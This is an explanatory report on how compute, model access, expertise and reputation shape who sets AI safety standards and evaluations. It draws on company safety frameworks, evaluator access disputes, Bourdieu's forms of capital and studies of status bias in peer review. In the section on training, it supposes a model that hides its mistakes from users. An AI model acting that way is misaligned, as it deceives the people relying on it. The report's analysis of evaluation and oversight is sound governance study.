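# Who shapes AI safety standards and evaluations: the influence of compute, model access and expertise

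## What are AI safety standards and evaluations, and who makes them?

AI safety evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. AI safety standards are published documents that set out agreed requirements or methods, including methods for running such tests. Companies and governments use both when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. Nobody can measure a model's safety directly, so the people who write the tests and set the limits decide much of what "safe" means in practice.

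The people who make AI safety standards and evaluations have unequal resources. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, own the models and much of the computing power (compute) needed to test them. Others have specialist knowledge, public authority or a trusted name. It is hard to establish which of these advantages give an organisation influence over the rules, and how much.

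The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines an evaluation broadly, as a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and one scoring method, so that anyone can compare systems' scores. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its failures, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. These results have no consequences by themselves. A risk threshold attaches consequences to them by setting a limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk that triggers some action once a system exceeds it.

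Developers write their thresholds into safety frameworks, documents that state which dangers the company will test for and what it will do when a model proves dangerous. The non-profit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such a document in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical".

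A formal standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", according to Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary. A company framework meets neither condition, because the company both writes and approves it. People in the field often call all of these things "standards", which hides the difference. The difference matters here because a consensus procedure gives other parties a chance to object.

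### One worry, from definition to legal duty

Suppose a new model might help a novice break into a computer network. The test below is invented, but the company thresholds and legal texts are real.

Evaluating a model's cyber risk first requires defining who is a novice, what counts as help and which networks matter. Each developer currently sets its own definitions, and they differ. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, Microsoft set its High level at meaningful help to "a low-to-medium skilled actor" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Amazon's threshold was enabling a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities. OpenAI's High threshold didn't refer to novices. It applied to models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole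 attacks against reasonably hardened targets. A model that coached one beginner through one destructive attack could therefore meet Microsoft's threshold but not OpenAI's.

A benchmark of security puzzles is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it measures only what the model can do alone. An uplift study more directly addresses the worry that a model could help people carry out attacks. Suppose an evaluator recruits 200 novices, gives 100 of them the model and the other 100 only a search engine, and sets them all on the same practice network. If 18 people in the first group break in and 6 in the second, the difference of 12 depends on many choices, including how many hours the novices had and whether the model's refusals of dangerous requests were switched off. An outside evaluator can choose the network and the hours, but only the developer can supply a version of the model without refusals.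 Often a single organisation makes all of these choices because, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models.

Someone also has to set the pass mark, because no test can determine whether twelve extra break-ins per hundred novices are too many. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. They also note that company frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

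In 2026 OpenAI assessed its model Astra against a threshold it had set itself. In August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had. That conclusion committed the company to stronger safeguards, so a company that assesses itself does not necessarily decide in its own favour. But OpenAI can also change the threshold. Between the two announcements it disclosed that it was rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

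A standards committee might now specify how to run a study of this kind. The main international committee for AI is a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations that work through national standards bodies. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, describes a system in which stakeholders, mostly from industry, draft voluntary standards by consensus, which governments may then adopt into law. A committee could in principle set the pass mark as well, but recent government guidance, which is less formal than a standard, has covered only procedure. A guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope, so evaluators who follow it will run cleaner tests but still won't know what score is too dangerous.

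Last, a legislature can create a duty. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, including the thresholds that they use to identify catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. In both cases public authority imposes the duty to have a limit and the company chooses where to put it. (European committees also draft "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request, which give companies another route to compliance.)

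The worry that AI could help a novice carry out a cyberattack may be lost when it is turned into a rule. The European code's entry on cyber offence includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which fits the novice well. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and its clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. A novice who directs each step of the attack seems to fall outside that clause, whether or not its drafters intended this.

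### Who holds what, and who needs it

No organisation along this route has everything it needs. The table shows what each kind of actor controls and what it must get from others.

| Actor | What it controls | What it must obtain from others |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Models and their internals; compute; release decisions; their own thresholds; the terms of outside access | Outside credibility; specialist knowledge, for instance of biology; legal permission where a law demands it |
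| Non-profit and commercial evaluators (METR, SecureBio; Accenture) | Test designs; specialist staff; their findings, where the contract lets them publish | Model access, time, compute, contact with company staff, money |
| Government institutes (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States) | Official guidance; the power to convene; public authority | Budgets from legislatures; models and technical experience from developers |
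| Standards committees (the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI) | The wording of formal standards | Experts' unpaid or employer-paid time; consensus; adoption by markets or governments |
| Universities | New methods and benchmarks; training of future evaluators | Grants, compute, model access, and someone to take up the methods |
| Funders (foundations, government grant programmes) | Which organisations and questions get money | Capable organisations to fund; they hold no models themselves |
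| Civil society groups | Knowledge of harms to particular people; public pressure | Money, technical staff, seats on committees, sight of drafts |

METR and AI developers depend on each other, but METR depends more on developers because it cannot test an unreleased model without them, while they can test their models without METR. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) includes METR's disclosure that it has an incentive to keep relations with the companies cordial, because it works with their non-public models and gets product access without paying the full compute cost. Kerry expects most civil society groups to lack the skills or resources for active work on standards, and suggests that foundations pay for their participation.

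### Control, competence and status

One explanation for why some organisations have more say than others is that they own what others need, and can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. If this is right, an evaluation should change when access changes, even if the evaluator's skill stays the same. Something close to this happened to SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release, although twenty or more are often necessary, according to an evaluators' code of conduct. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, though its biologists knew no less than before, and in the end got four days. The case shows that a developer can control how deep a test goes, but it leaves open how much OpenAI heeded SecureBio's findings.

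The competence explanation is more charitable. It holds that evaluation is difficult, a few organisations understand it best, and others are right to listen to them. A proposal that won on its merits, even though its author owned nothing the audience needed, would be evidence for this explanation. Kerry offers some evidence of this kind. Participants in international committees said that Chinese attempts to game the process mostly failed because the procedure weeded out weak proposals. Committee members have some reason to think well of their own committees, so their accounts are only suggestive.

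Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match the development team role for role. Developers already employ people in all of those roles. On his view, they would have a lot of influence even in a perfectly fair process, so the number of industry experts in a room does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

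Outside experts and the company that controls a model can also each shape part of a single decision. According to xAI's framework, as quoted by METR, the developer built a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio. xAI then adopted its own pass mark, accepting for release any model that answered fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions.

The third candidate is status, where a good reputation earns an organisation more deference than its work deserves. Sociologists such as Pierre Bourdieu have long argued that people can mistake advantage for merit. Strong evidence of this would be two identical proposals that were received differently when only one carried a famous organisation's name. Without such a comparison, status and competence are very hard to separate. For instance, the NAAIMES guide refers readers to METR's protocol for testing AI agents, either because NAAIMES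 judged it the best available or perhaps because METR is well known.

An organisation can also lose influence because of its reputation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Such attacks favour the status explanation if they lower an evaluator's standing regardless of the quality of its tests. But if the critics can show that the ties bias the tests, their complaint is about the evaluator's work.

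The history of company frameworks is hard to explain with a single cause. METR, an evaluator rather than a frontier developer, says it introduced the idea in 2023. Control therefore does not explain where the idea came from, but it may explain why the idea spread so easily, since each company that adopted it could still set its own thresholds. The explanations also reinforce one another. Evaluators with access learn things that outsiders cannot, the resulting work builds their reputation, and that reputation helps them win more access. Finding that the best-known evaluators have the most access is therefore weak evidence of whether access or reputation came first.

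### Why taking part does not prove influence

The number of seats, signatures and submissions an organization has measures its participation in standard-setting, not its influence. A committee member can attend every meeting without changing a sentence of the standard. A company can also shape the text without attending at all, because the drafters already rely on its methods.

The United States government's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, illustrates both problems. NIST invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Responses came from civil rights organisations, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and from academics, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Both letters show that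 these groups took part. To find out whether they had influence, one would compare the draft with a later version and look for changes that match a particular request. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so an outsider who found such a change could not easily tell how many other people had asked for it.

The first public draft already reflected the experience that the institute's AI centre had gained with leading American AI organisations. Any influence those organisations had came before that draft, so a comparison of later drafts would also miss it. Identifying that influence would require earlier drafts, minutes and correspondence, as well as an account of what the drafters would have written without it.

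Natural experiments come closer to answering that last question. In these, an outside event changes one resource but not the others. For example, a new rule might take away some members' votes, or a developer might open its models to only half of the qualified applicants because it has no room for more. If the affected organisations lose or gain influence while their expertise and reputation stay the same, control of that resource is the likely reason. In the second example, the developer has to choose among applicants almost arbitrarily. If it picks evaluators it already admires, the effects of control, expertise and reputation can't be separated.

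Refusals of access are easier to find, and they show what an owner will withhold and what outsiders will accept. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI took in assessors from four outside organisations in November 2026, and a critic of the terms said that none of them could read the company's internal messages. All four had signed anyway. That fits the control explanation, unless the assessors thought they could do the job without the messages. Ruling this out would require knowing what they had asked for before they signed.

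## Why would resources turn into authority, and does reputation matter apart from quality?

A developer that owns a model can set the terms on which others test it. But ownership doesn't explain why a government agency would ask that developer what the test should measure, or why other researchers would accept the answer. People usually defer to someone they regard as an expert on such questions, so the control explanation must also cover how an organisation with money and computing power comes to count as an authority. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered one explanation. The American sociologist Robert Merton began a separate line of research into whether a reputation brings rewards beyond those the same work would earn anonymously. Researchers have tested Merton's idea with experiments and near-experiments, while Bourdieu's is harder to test.

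### Bourdieu's kinds of capital

*The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) defines capital as accumulated labour. Capital takes time to build up and can produce more of itself, so those who hold it start each new contest ahead. Bourdieu contrasts this with roulette, where each spin is independent of the last. He argues that economists recognised only the capital that people can turn directly into money, and he adds two further kinds.

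Cultural capital is knowledge and skill in a broad sense. It can exist in a person, in objects such as books and instruments, or in an official qualification. People have to spend their own time acquiring the personal kind, because nobody else can do the learning for them. Social capital is what a person can draw on through lasting connections, so it depends on both the number of connections and the resources those people have.

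A company can buy a machine with economic capital alone, but using it takes skill that the owner must have or hire. Bourdieu expected skilled staff to gain power as machines required more skill, unless owners could make them compete with one another. He also saw that an expert's approval is valuable partly because it looks independent, and that paying the expert can make it look less so. A developer that pays an outside evaluator has the same problem.

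Economic capital can become social or cultural capital, but only through work. Money buys some things at once, but a favour from a well-placed friend depends on a relationship that someone has kept up for years, apparently for its own sake, and nobody can buy that on the day they need it. Bourdieu thought that the better people hide the economic side of an exchange, the more they risk losing in the conversion. A gift may bring no gratitude, and a degree may be worth less than the family expected by the time the student finishes it.

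Symbolic capital is capital that other people no longer recognise as capital and take for legitimate competence. Suppose a family pays for ten extra years of study and the child then wins a post by examination. Everyone credits the child's ability, which is real, but overlooks the years of free time that produced it. If the family had bought the post instead, nobody would trust the child's judgement in it. Bourdieu therefore held that the kinds of capital derived from economic capital have their special effects only as long as people, including the holders, overlook that origin. On his account the holders usually believe in their own merit and often have some, so he wasn't alleging fraud.

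Which kinds of capital count depends on the field, a social arena whose members compete over a shared stake. Bourdieu (1975), in *La spécificité du champ scientifique*, describes science as a competition for a monopoly of scientific authority, which he defines as both technical ability and social power. He thought it futile to separate the two. A scientist's only audience tends to be rival scientists, who have the skill and the motive to find mistakes. A field is more autonomous the more its members depend on the judgment of such rivals and the less they depend on governments or owners. In a highly autonomous field, even someone who wants only power has to compete with arguments and evidence, because no other means is legitimate. Bourdieu's *Social uses of science* (2019 edition) distinguishes a scientist's social capital from the specific capital that rests almost entirely on recognition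 by peers.

AI safety testing looks much less autonomous than that. Evaluators judge one another's methods, but developers and officials also decide whose work gets used, and many officials can't check the methods themselves. For example, xAI developed biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio and then set its own pass mark, without needing rival evaluators to agree. If Bourdieu was right, outside resources such as money and compute should count for more in a field like this than in, say, pure mathematics.

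### From compute to a committee seat

Applied to AI safety, Bourdieu's account suggests a sequence like this one:

1. A company buys compute.
2. Its engineers use the compute to train a model.
3. Its researchers publish work on the model.
4. Other people in the field come to regard those researchers as authorities.
5. A standards committee or government agency gives them a seat where it decides what to test.

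The first two steps need little argument. The company turns money into machines, and hires people with the skill to use them.

There is reasonable evidence for the third. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. Shevlane describes the usual research project as training a model with some change, running it on standard tasks and writing up the comparison. Researchers without much compute can't do this with the largest models. A model's owner has a further advantage in safety research, because some studies need a version of the model without refusals. But a company can train a model and publish nothing about it, and companies may differ in what they choose to publish.

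On the fourth step, Shevlane reports that a paper at a major conference brings a researcher status, that job advertisements often ask for such papers, and that corporate laboratories and universities sometimes consider them when deciding promotions. These are examples of employers recognizing individuals, so it is an inference that a company as a whole gains standing in the same way. It is a further inference that a reputation for building capable models carries over into a reputation for judging whether they are safe. The two skills overlap, but someone could easily be excellent at building models and mediocre at judging their safety.

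The fifth step is conjecture. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks did reflect what its AI centre had learned from leading American AI organisations. That fits the sequence, but it fits equally well if the centre simply asked the people who knew most, or the people whose models it needed. A company may also be able to skip the middle steps and gain a committee seat without publications or recognition, by paying an employee's salary while she attends meetings. Staff who move between companies and agencies could provide another route.

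Bourdieu's account adds something to the control explanation only if authority depends on people overlooking the resources it came from. If a committee member's colleagues think she is there because her employer owns a data centre, they will treat her as a representative of her employer's interests and bargain with her. If they think she is there because she wrote the best papers on the subject, they will listen to her and perhaps adopt her definitions. Both beliefs could be true of the same person, since the data centre may have made the papers possible.

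Bourdieu also expected those with the most capital to gain power over the rules of the field, and to favour rules that suit the capital they hold. In safety testing, they might prefer methods that only well-equipped organisations can run. A committee could also prefer such methods because they measure danger better, so their adoption alone wouldn't show that self-interest had shaped the choice.

### Reputation as a signal

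In 1968, Merton named the Matthew effect after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that whoever has will receive more. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, quote his definition that scientists of considerable repute receive more recognition for a particular contribution than those who have not yet made their mark. They distinguish two possible causes. Readers may think better of a paper because of who wrote it, or a famous scientist may attract money, equipment and good students and then write better papers, in which case a reputation that began as luck becomes deserved.

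Small differences can start the process. The French Academy had forty seats, so someone of nearly equal talent was always left in what Merton called the 41st chair, without the title of "immortal" that members received. Bourdieu noticed the same thing about competitive examinations, where the last person to pass and the first to fail may have had almost identical marks. A developer that gives four evaluators access to a model and turns away a fifth could create a similar gap in status.

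The sociologist Joel Podolny extended the idea to markets. In a 1993 study, summarised in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009), he measured the status of investment banks by their position in the advertisements that announced new securities. Higher-status banks earned a larger margin between cost and price on a given offering. In later work with Benjamin, he found that high-status wineries charged more for wine of equivalent quality. Podolny's explanation was that buyers who can't judge a product directly use the producer's standing as a signal, so they should rely on it most where quality is hardest to see.

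A simple model of learning shows why. Suppose an official reads a proposed safety test. She forms an impression of its quality from the text, and she also has an expectation based on the author's reputation. Her best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × expectation

The weight w equals V / (V + N), where V is the variance in quality among proposals from authors with the same reputation and N is the variance of the error in her own impression. If she can check the proposal easily, N is small, w is close to 1 and the reputation hardly matters. If she can't, w falls towards 0 and she relies mostly on the reputation.

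Suppose a reviewer expects a proposal from a famous evaluator to earn 70 points out of 100 and one from an unknown evaluator to earn 50. The two submit identical proposals, which look to her like a 60. Her score is a weighted average, with weight w on her own reading and the rest on her expectation. With w at 0.9, she scores them 61 and 59, a gap of 2 points. With w at 0.2, she scores them 68 and 52, a gap of 16.

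She can do this without being vain or prejudiced. If famous evaluators really do produce better tests on average, she is making the best use of what she knows, though the unknown evaluator still loses 8 points on work that deserved 60. But her expectations may be wrong. Simcoe and Waguespack point out that economists usually assume people read such signals correctly on average, whereas sociologists of status do not. A signal can also outlast the conditions that made it informative. An evaluator might earn its reputation by testing chatbots and keep it once the important risks come instead from systems that act on their own, where its methods work less well.

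Much safety testing meets the condition that quality is hard to observe. The outcomes people most want to prevent are rare or have never happened, so nobody can look up how often an evaluator's verdicts proved right. Few outsiders can rerun a test on an unreleased model. Many tests also require expertise in two subjects, and a biologist who can judge the questions in a bioweapons test may not know whether the evaluator got the best performance out of the model. Azoulay and colleagues note that "uncertainty" in this literature generally means not knowing the range of possible qualities, rather than knowing the odds, and that seems to describe much safety work.

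Some of it is easy to check, however. Anyone with the code and the questions can rerun a public benchmark on a released model. So a famous name should help more when a committee asks whether a score means the model is dangerous than when it asks whether the score is reproducible.

### What happens when readers can't see the name

Merton told a story about the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee once received a manuscript of his without his name on it and rejected it as the work of a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they decided it had merit.

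Simcoe and Waguespack found a large-scale version of this accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone can propose a protocol there by submitting a document called an Internet Draft. The IETF's secretariat announced each draft by email with its authors' names. From 1999, as submissions grew, the clerks sometimes typed "et al" in place of names when they were busy, mostly just before a meeting, and their workload was unrelated to the authors' eminence.

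Drafts from the pre-meeting rush might still have been less polished than others, so the researchers compared the effect of hiding a prominent name with the effect of hiding an ordinary one. They counted an author as prominent if he or she had ever chaired an IETF working group, a role roughly like a journal editor's.

The main sample was 3,719 drafts that individuals submitted between 2000 and 2003. When the email showed every name and no author was a chair, 5.5% of drafts reached publication. The rate was 10 percentage points higher when the email showed a chair's name. When "et al" hid the chair's name, that advantage shrank by 6.6 points, to 3.4. About two-thirds of the benefit of having a chair as an author therefore came from readers seeing the name in the email, even though they could find it on the first page of the draft. (The version published in 2011 puts the share at up to three-quarters.)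 The estimate depends heavily on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair, so the exact fraction is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

The most likely mechanism is attention. The IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each, and nobody could read them all. Drafts with a visible chair came up on more of the organisation's email lists. They also seem to have drawn more replies and gone through more revisions, though those two results were statistically weaker. A draft that nobody discusses doesn't improve, and its authors may give up.

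It is less clear that readers were responding to rank. When Simcoe and Waguespack accounted for how many documents the authors had already published with the IETF, hiding that record still lowered a draft's chances, but hiding a chair's name made almost no further difference. A publication record is closer to evidence of competence than the title of chair is. An author's name suggests both, as well as the author's political influence, and the experiment can't separate them.

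Hiding names had no effect among 1,326 drafts from the IETF's working groups. The groups had often more or less commissioned these drafts, and they paid them more attention than individual submissions. They published 47% of them, compared with 7% of individual submissions. Only working-group drafts can become formal IETF standards, so the best evidence that status matters in a standards body comes from proposals that had no direct route to becoming standards. Simcoe and Waguespack think names had no effect on working-group drafts because people stop relying on them once they look closely. Another possibility is that working-group members already knew who had written a draft, even when the email hid the names.

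Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had firmer control over what readers knew. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with some 54,000 citations, had written a paper with Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42. The team sent it to reviewers for a finance journal under Smith's name alone, under Inoua's name alone, or with no name. According to the account in *Pandora's Box*, they approached 3,300 researchers and 821 agreed to review. The acceptance rate was 38.5% among those who saw Smith's name, 30.7% among those who saw none and 28.5% among those who saw Inoua's. (These rates presumably leave out people who never replied, since 821 is only a quarter of 3,300.)

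People who accept an invitation because they admire Smith might also be kinder to his paper. The team therefore took reviewers who had accepted without seeing any name and randomly assigned them to one of the three versions. Of the reviewers who saw Smith as the author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no author and 65% of those who saw Inoua. They had all read the same paper, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

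This is close to the ideal comparison of two identical proposals under different names. The bias is also harder to excuse than what happened at the IETF, because these reviewers had already agreed to read the paper and didn't need a name to decide whether to read it. But the result comes from one paper, and the gap in fame between the two names was about as wide as possible. The names may also have suggested different origins for the authors, so another kind of prejudice could account for part of the difference in the reviews.

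The third study found a much smaller effect. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, periodically appoints scientists as investigators, which brings both prestige and a large research budget. To separate the effect of the prestige from that of the budget, Azoulay and colleagues looked at papers that the winners had published before their appointment, since the appointment couldn't have improved them. They matched each of 3,636 such papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The papers in each pair had the same journal, year, number of authors and position of the scientist in the author list, and similar citation histories up to the appointment.

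The winners' older papers gained citations afterwards, but the gain was small and short-lived. For comparison, the researchers also used the method of most earlier studies, matching scientists with similar careers instead of matching papers, and looking at work published after the appointment. By that method, they estimated that the winners' papers gained 10 extra citations, or 12%. Much of the apparent status effect in ordinary data is therefore probably due to differences in quality or resources that researchers failed to measure.

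Podolny's prediction about uncertainty had more support. The prize had more effect on papers that appeared in lower-impact journals, covered new areas of science or combined several fields, and on winners who had been less established beforehand. In MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Azoulay observed that the prize mattered more where there was more reason to doubt the science or the scientist. New methods that combine several subjects are common in AI safety.

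Other studies have found little or no effect. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, examined a conference on theoretical computer science whose reviewers learned the authors' names only after submitting a first review. Reviewers then changed the overall score in only 7.1% of reviews, and the changes showed no statistically significant relationship with the rank of the authors' institutions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports a similar result for reviews of abstracts. The conference result is roughly what the learning model predicts, since a reviewer can check a proof and these reviewers had already committed to a score. But any null result like this would be easy to explain away, and the size of the effect clearly varies a lot between settings.

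None of these studies concerns AI safety. They also cover individual authors, while the reputations that matter in safety testing mostly belong to organisations, which can hire and lose the people who earned them. And they measure publication, reviews and citations rather than the adoption of standards. A famous laboratory's name may get its proposal read first without getting it adopted, particularly if other committee members have commercial reasons to object.

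Nor is deference always a mistake. Simcoe and Waguespack tried to find out whether IETF participants had given chairs an easy ride. If they had, weak drafts by chairs would have got through, and the chairs' published documents should have earned fewer citations on average. They earned more citations from other IETF documents and about the same number from patents, while the result for academic articles was inconclusive. The researchers tentatively concluded that the names had carried real information about quality. (The extra citations within the IETF might themselves be deference, which is why they also looked outside it.)

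An official with a hundred comment letters and a week to read them can reasonably start with the organisations whose earlier work was good. But a small group that has found a serious flaw in a test may then be read last. The best-known AI organisations also include the companies whose products will be tested. A good publication record is evidence only of their skill, so the official should also consider their interests when deciding what to expect from their letters.

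### Could any evidence count against Bourdieu?

Bourdieu's scheme doesn't explain any of the following outcomes, because it can be made to fit all of them after the event. If a company with a lot of compute gains a seat on a committee, it has converted its capital. If it tries and fails, that fits Bourdieu's point that conversion takes effort and is uncertain. If an unknown academic wins the argument instead, that can be taken as evidence that the field is autonomous. And if the company's researchers insist that they earned their seat on merit, that fits too, because holders of symbolic capital would sincerely believe it.

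Some of this looseness is deliberate. Bourdieu defends "open concepts" and says that many of the gaps people reproached him for were conscious choices (Bourdieu and Wacquant 1992). Open concepts let researchers adapt the scheme to each new field, but they have also let some researchers measure cultural capital as knowledge of high culture and others as educational attainment. Blunden (2004) thinks Bourdieu achieved a good deal but objects to his attempt to reduce every kind of subordination, including those of age and gender, to a single ordering principle.

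Bourdieu's claim that nobody can usefully separate technical ability from social power is more of a problem here, because anyone who wants to know whether a developer deserves its influence has to separate them. Huber and colleagues did so, at least in part, by changing the author's name on a paper while keeping the text the same. Bourdieu could reply that the reviewers' idea of a good paper is itself a product of their field, so even their verdicts on the anonymous version don't measure quality alone. That may be right, but the verdicts still differed because of the names, since the text was the same.

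The scheme is useful only if whoever applies it says in advance what would count against it. The claim about concealment is the most distinctive and probably the easiest to test. Researchers could give two groups of committee members the same proposal, and tell only one group how far the author's reputation rested on compute and privileged model access. If both groups deferred equally, deference wouldn't depend on overlooking where the authority came from, and "symbolic capital" would be just another name for reputation. METR's public disclosure of its incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies is an informal version of this test. If readers trust METR as much after reading the disclosure, that counts somewhat against Bourdieu, although they might also be rewarding its honesty.

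The sequence from compute to a committee seat could also be wrong. If two developers had similar compute and the same say over what gets tested, but one published a great deal of safety research and the other almost none, publication and recognition would not explain their influence, and control would be the better explanation. If organisations with little compute earned recognition as readily as those with a lot, economic capital would not be the root of authority in this field. METR's role in starting company safety frameworks is some evidence of this, but it is weak because METR gets access to models and products from the developers.

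A standards body could also deliberately do what the IETF did by accident and circulate some proposals without names or affiliations. This would work for proposals about wording or statistical method, but it would be much harder for proposals that rely on results from an unreleased model, because every reader would know which company could have run the test.

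## What does access to compute let an organisation decide?

Developers need compute to train the models that get tested, evaluators need it to run the tests, and researchers need it for experiments that lead to new tests. An organisation without much compute can't train a frontier model, or retrain one to find out why it misbehaves. It may have to stop a test early and so underestimate what a model can do. It can do research on small models but can't check whether the results hold for large ones.

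### The gap between companies and universities

Most AI models run on specialised chips called GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia GPU, at the end of 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

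If the academic's four GPUs were H100s, OpenAI's GPUs could do a month of their nonstop work in about six seconds. This is unfair because it compares one person with a company that also has customers to serve, but even a thousandth of OpenAI's compute would equal the GPUs of more than 400 such academics.

Researchers worried about this gap before most of today's compute existed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) credits Ahmed and Wahed (2020) with describing a "de-democratisation" of AI research, and Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) with showing that unequal compute also threatens independent scrutiny. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

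Companies also make nearly all the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. Epoch AI chose the models using criteria such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, so the list is incomplete and probably misses many small academic models.

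Frontier developers don't own most of the world's AI chips, though. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the global supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. From chip purchases, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the global supply. A government or foundation with enough money could rent compute too, whereas the owner of a closed model can refuse to share it. But the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much compute.

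### Training the models that get tested

A developer's training decisions determine which frontier models exist and how they behave, and outside evaluators have to work with the result. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes from users, and suspects that one stage of training caused this. The most direct check would be to retrain the model without that stage and repeat the test. An outsider would need compute and the developer's data and training code to do this, but Stanford HAI found that developers had released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. The developer therefore decides whether anyone can run this check, although an outsider can still report the behaviour.

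Open-weight models are a partial substitute. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, the numbers it learned in training, and run or modify it. Stanford HAI reports that one such model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. The institute has also released the training data and code for some of its models, so a university can study how training produces a particular behaviour without asking a company for help.

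Even this takes some compute, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of it keeps people from taking part even when models are open. Findings from small models may also not hold for larger ones. If a small model stops hiding its mistakes after a change to its training, only the owner of a much larger model can check whether the change works there too.

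### What one test costs

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős shows how quickly the cost of testing adds up. It contains 68 mathematical conjectures, mostly by Paul Erdős, that nobody had settled as of August 2026. To pass, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. The benchmark tests mathematics rather than safety, but Epoch AI published its costs in unusual detail, and testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network poses similar budget problems.

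In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. Testing one model could therefore cost up to $20,400, and testing all five up to $102,000. OpenAI's Astra settled two conjectures, a score of 3%, and the other four models settled none.

Testing Astra cost more than the testing software recorded. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. On those figures, the whole run cost about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom give roughly $20,000, which is what it would have cost if every attempt had stopped at the limit. They corrected the score by excluding a third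 solution, which had exceeded the limit at $405.

The mix-up shows that a developer's prices affect the test. A budget in dollars buys half as much work from Astra as from a model that costs half as much. If OpenAI cut its prices, Astra's score on this benchmark could rise without any change to the model.

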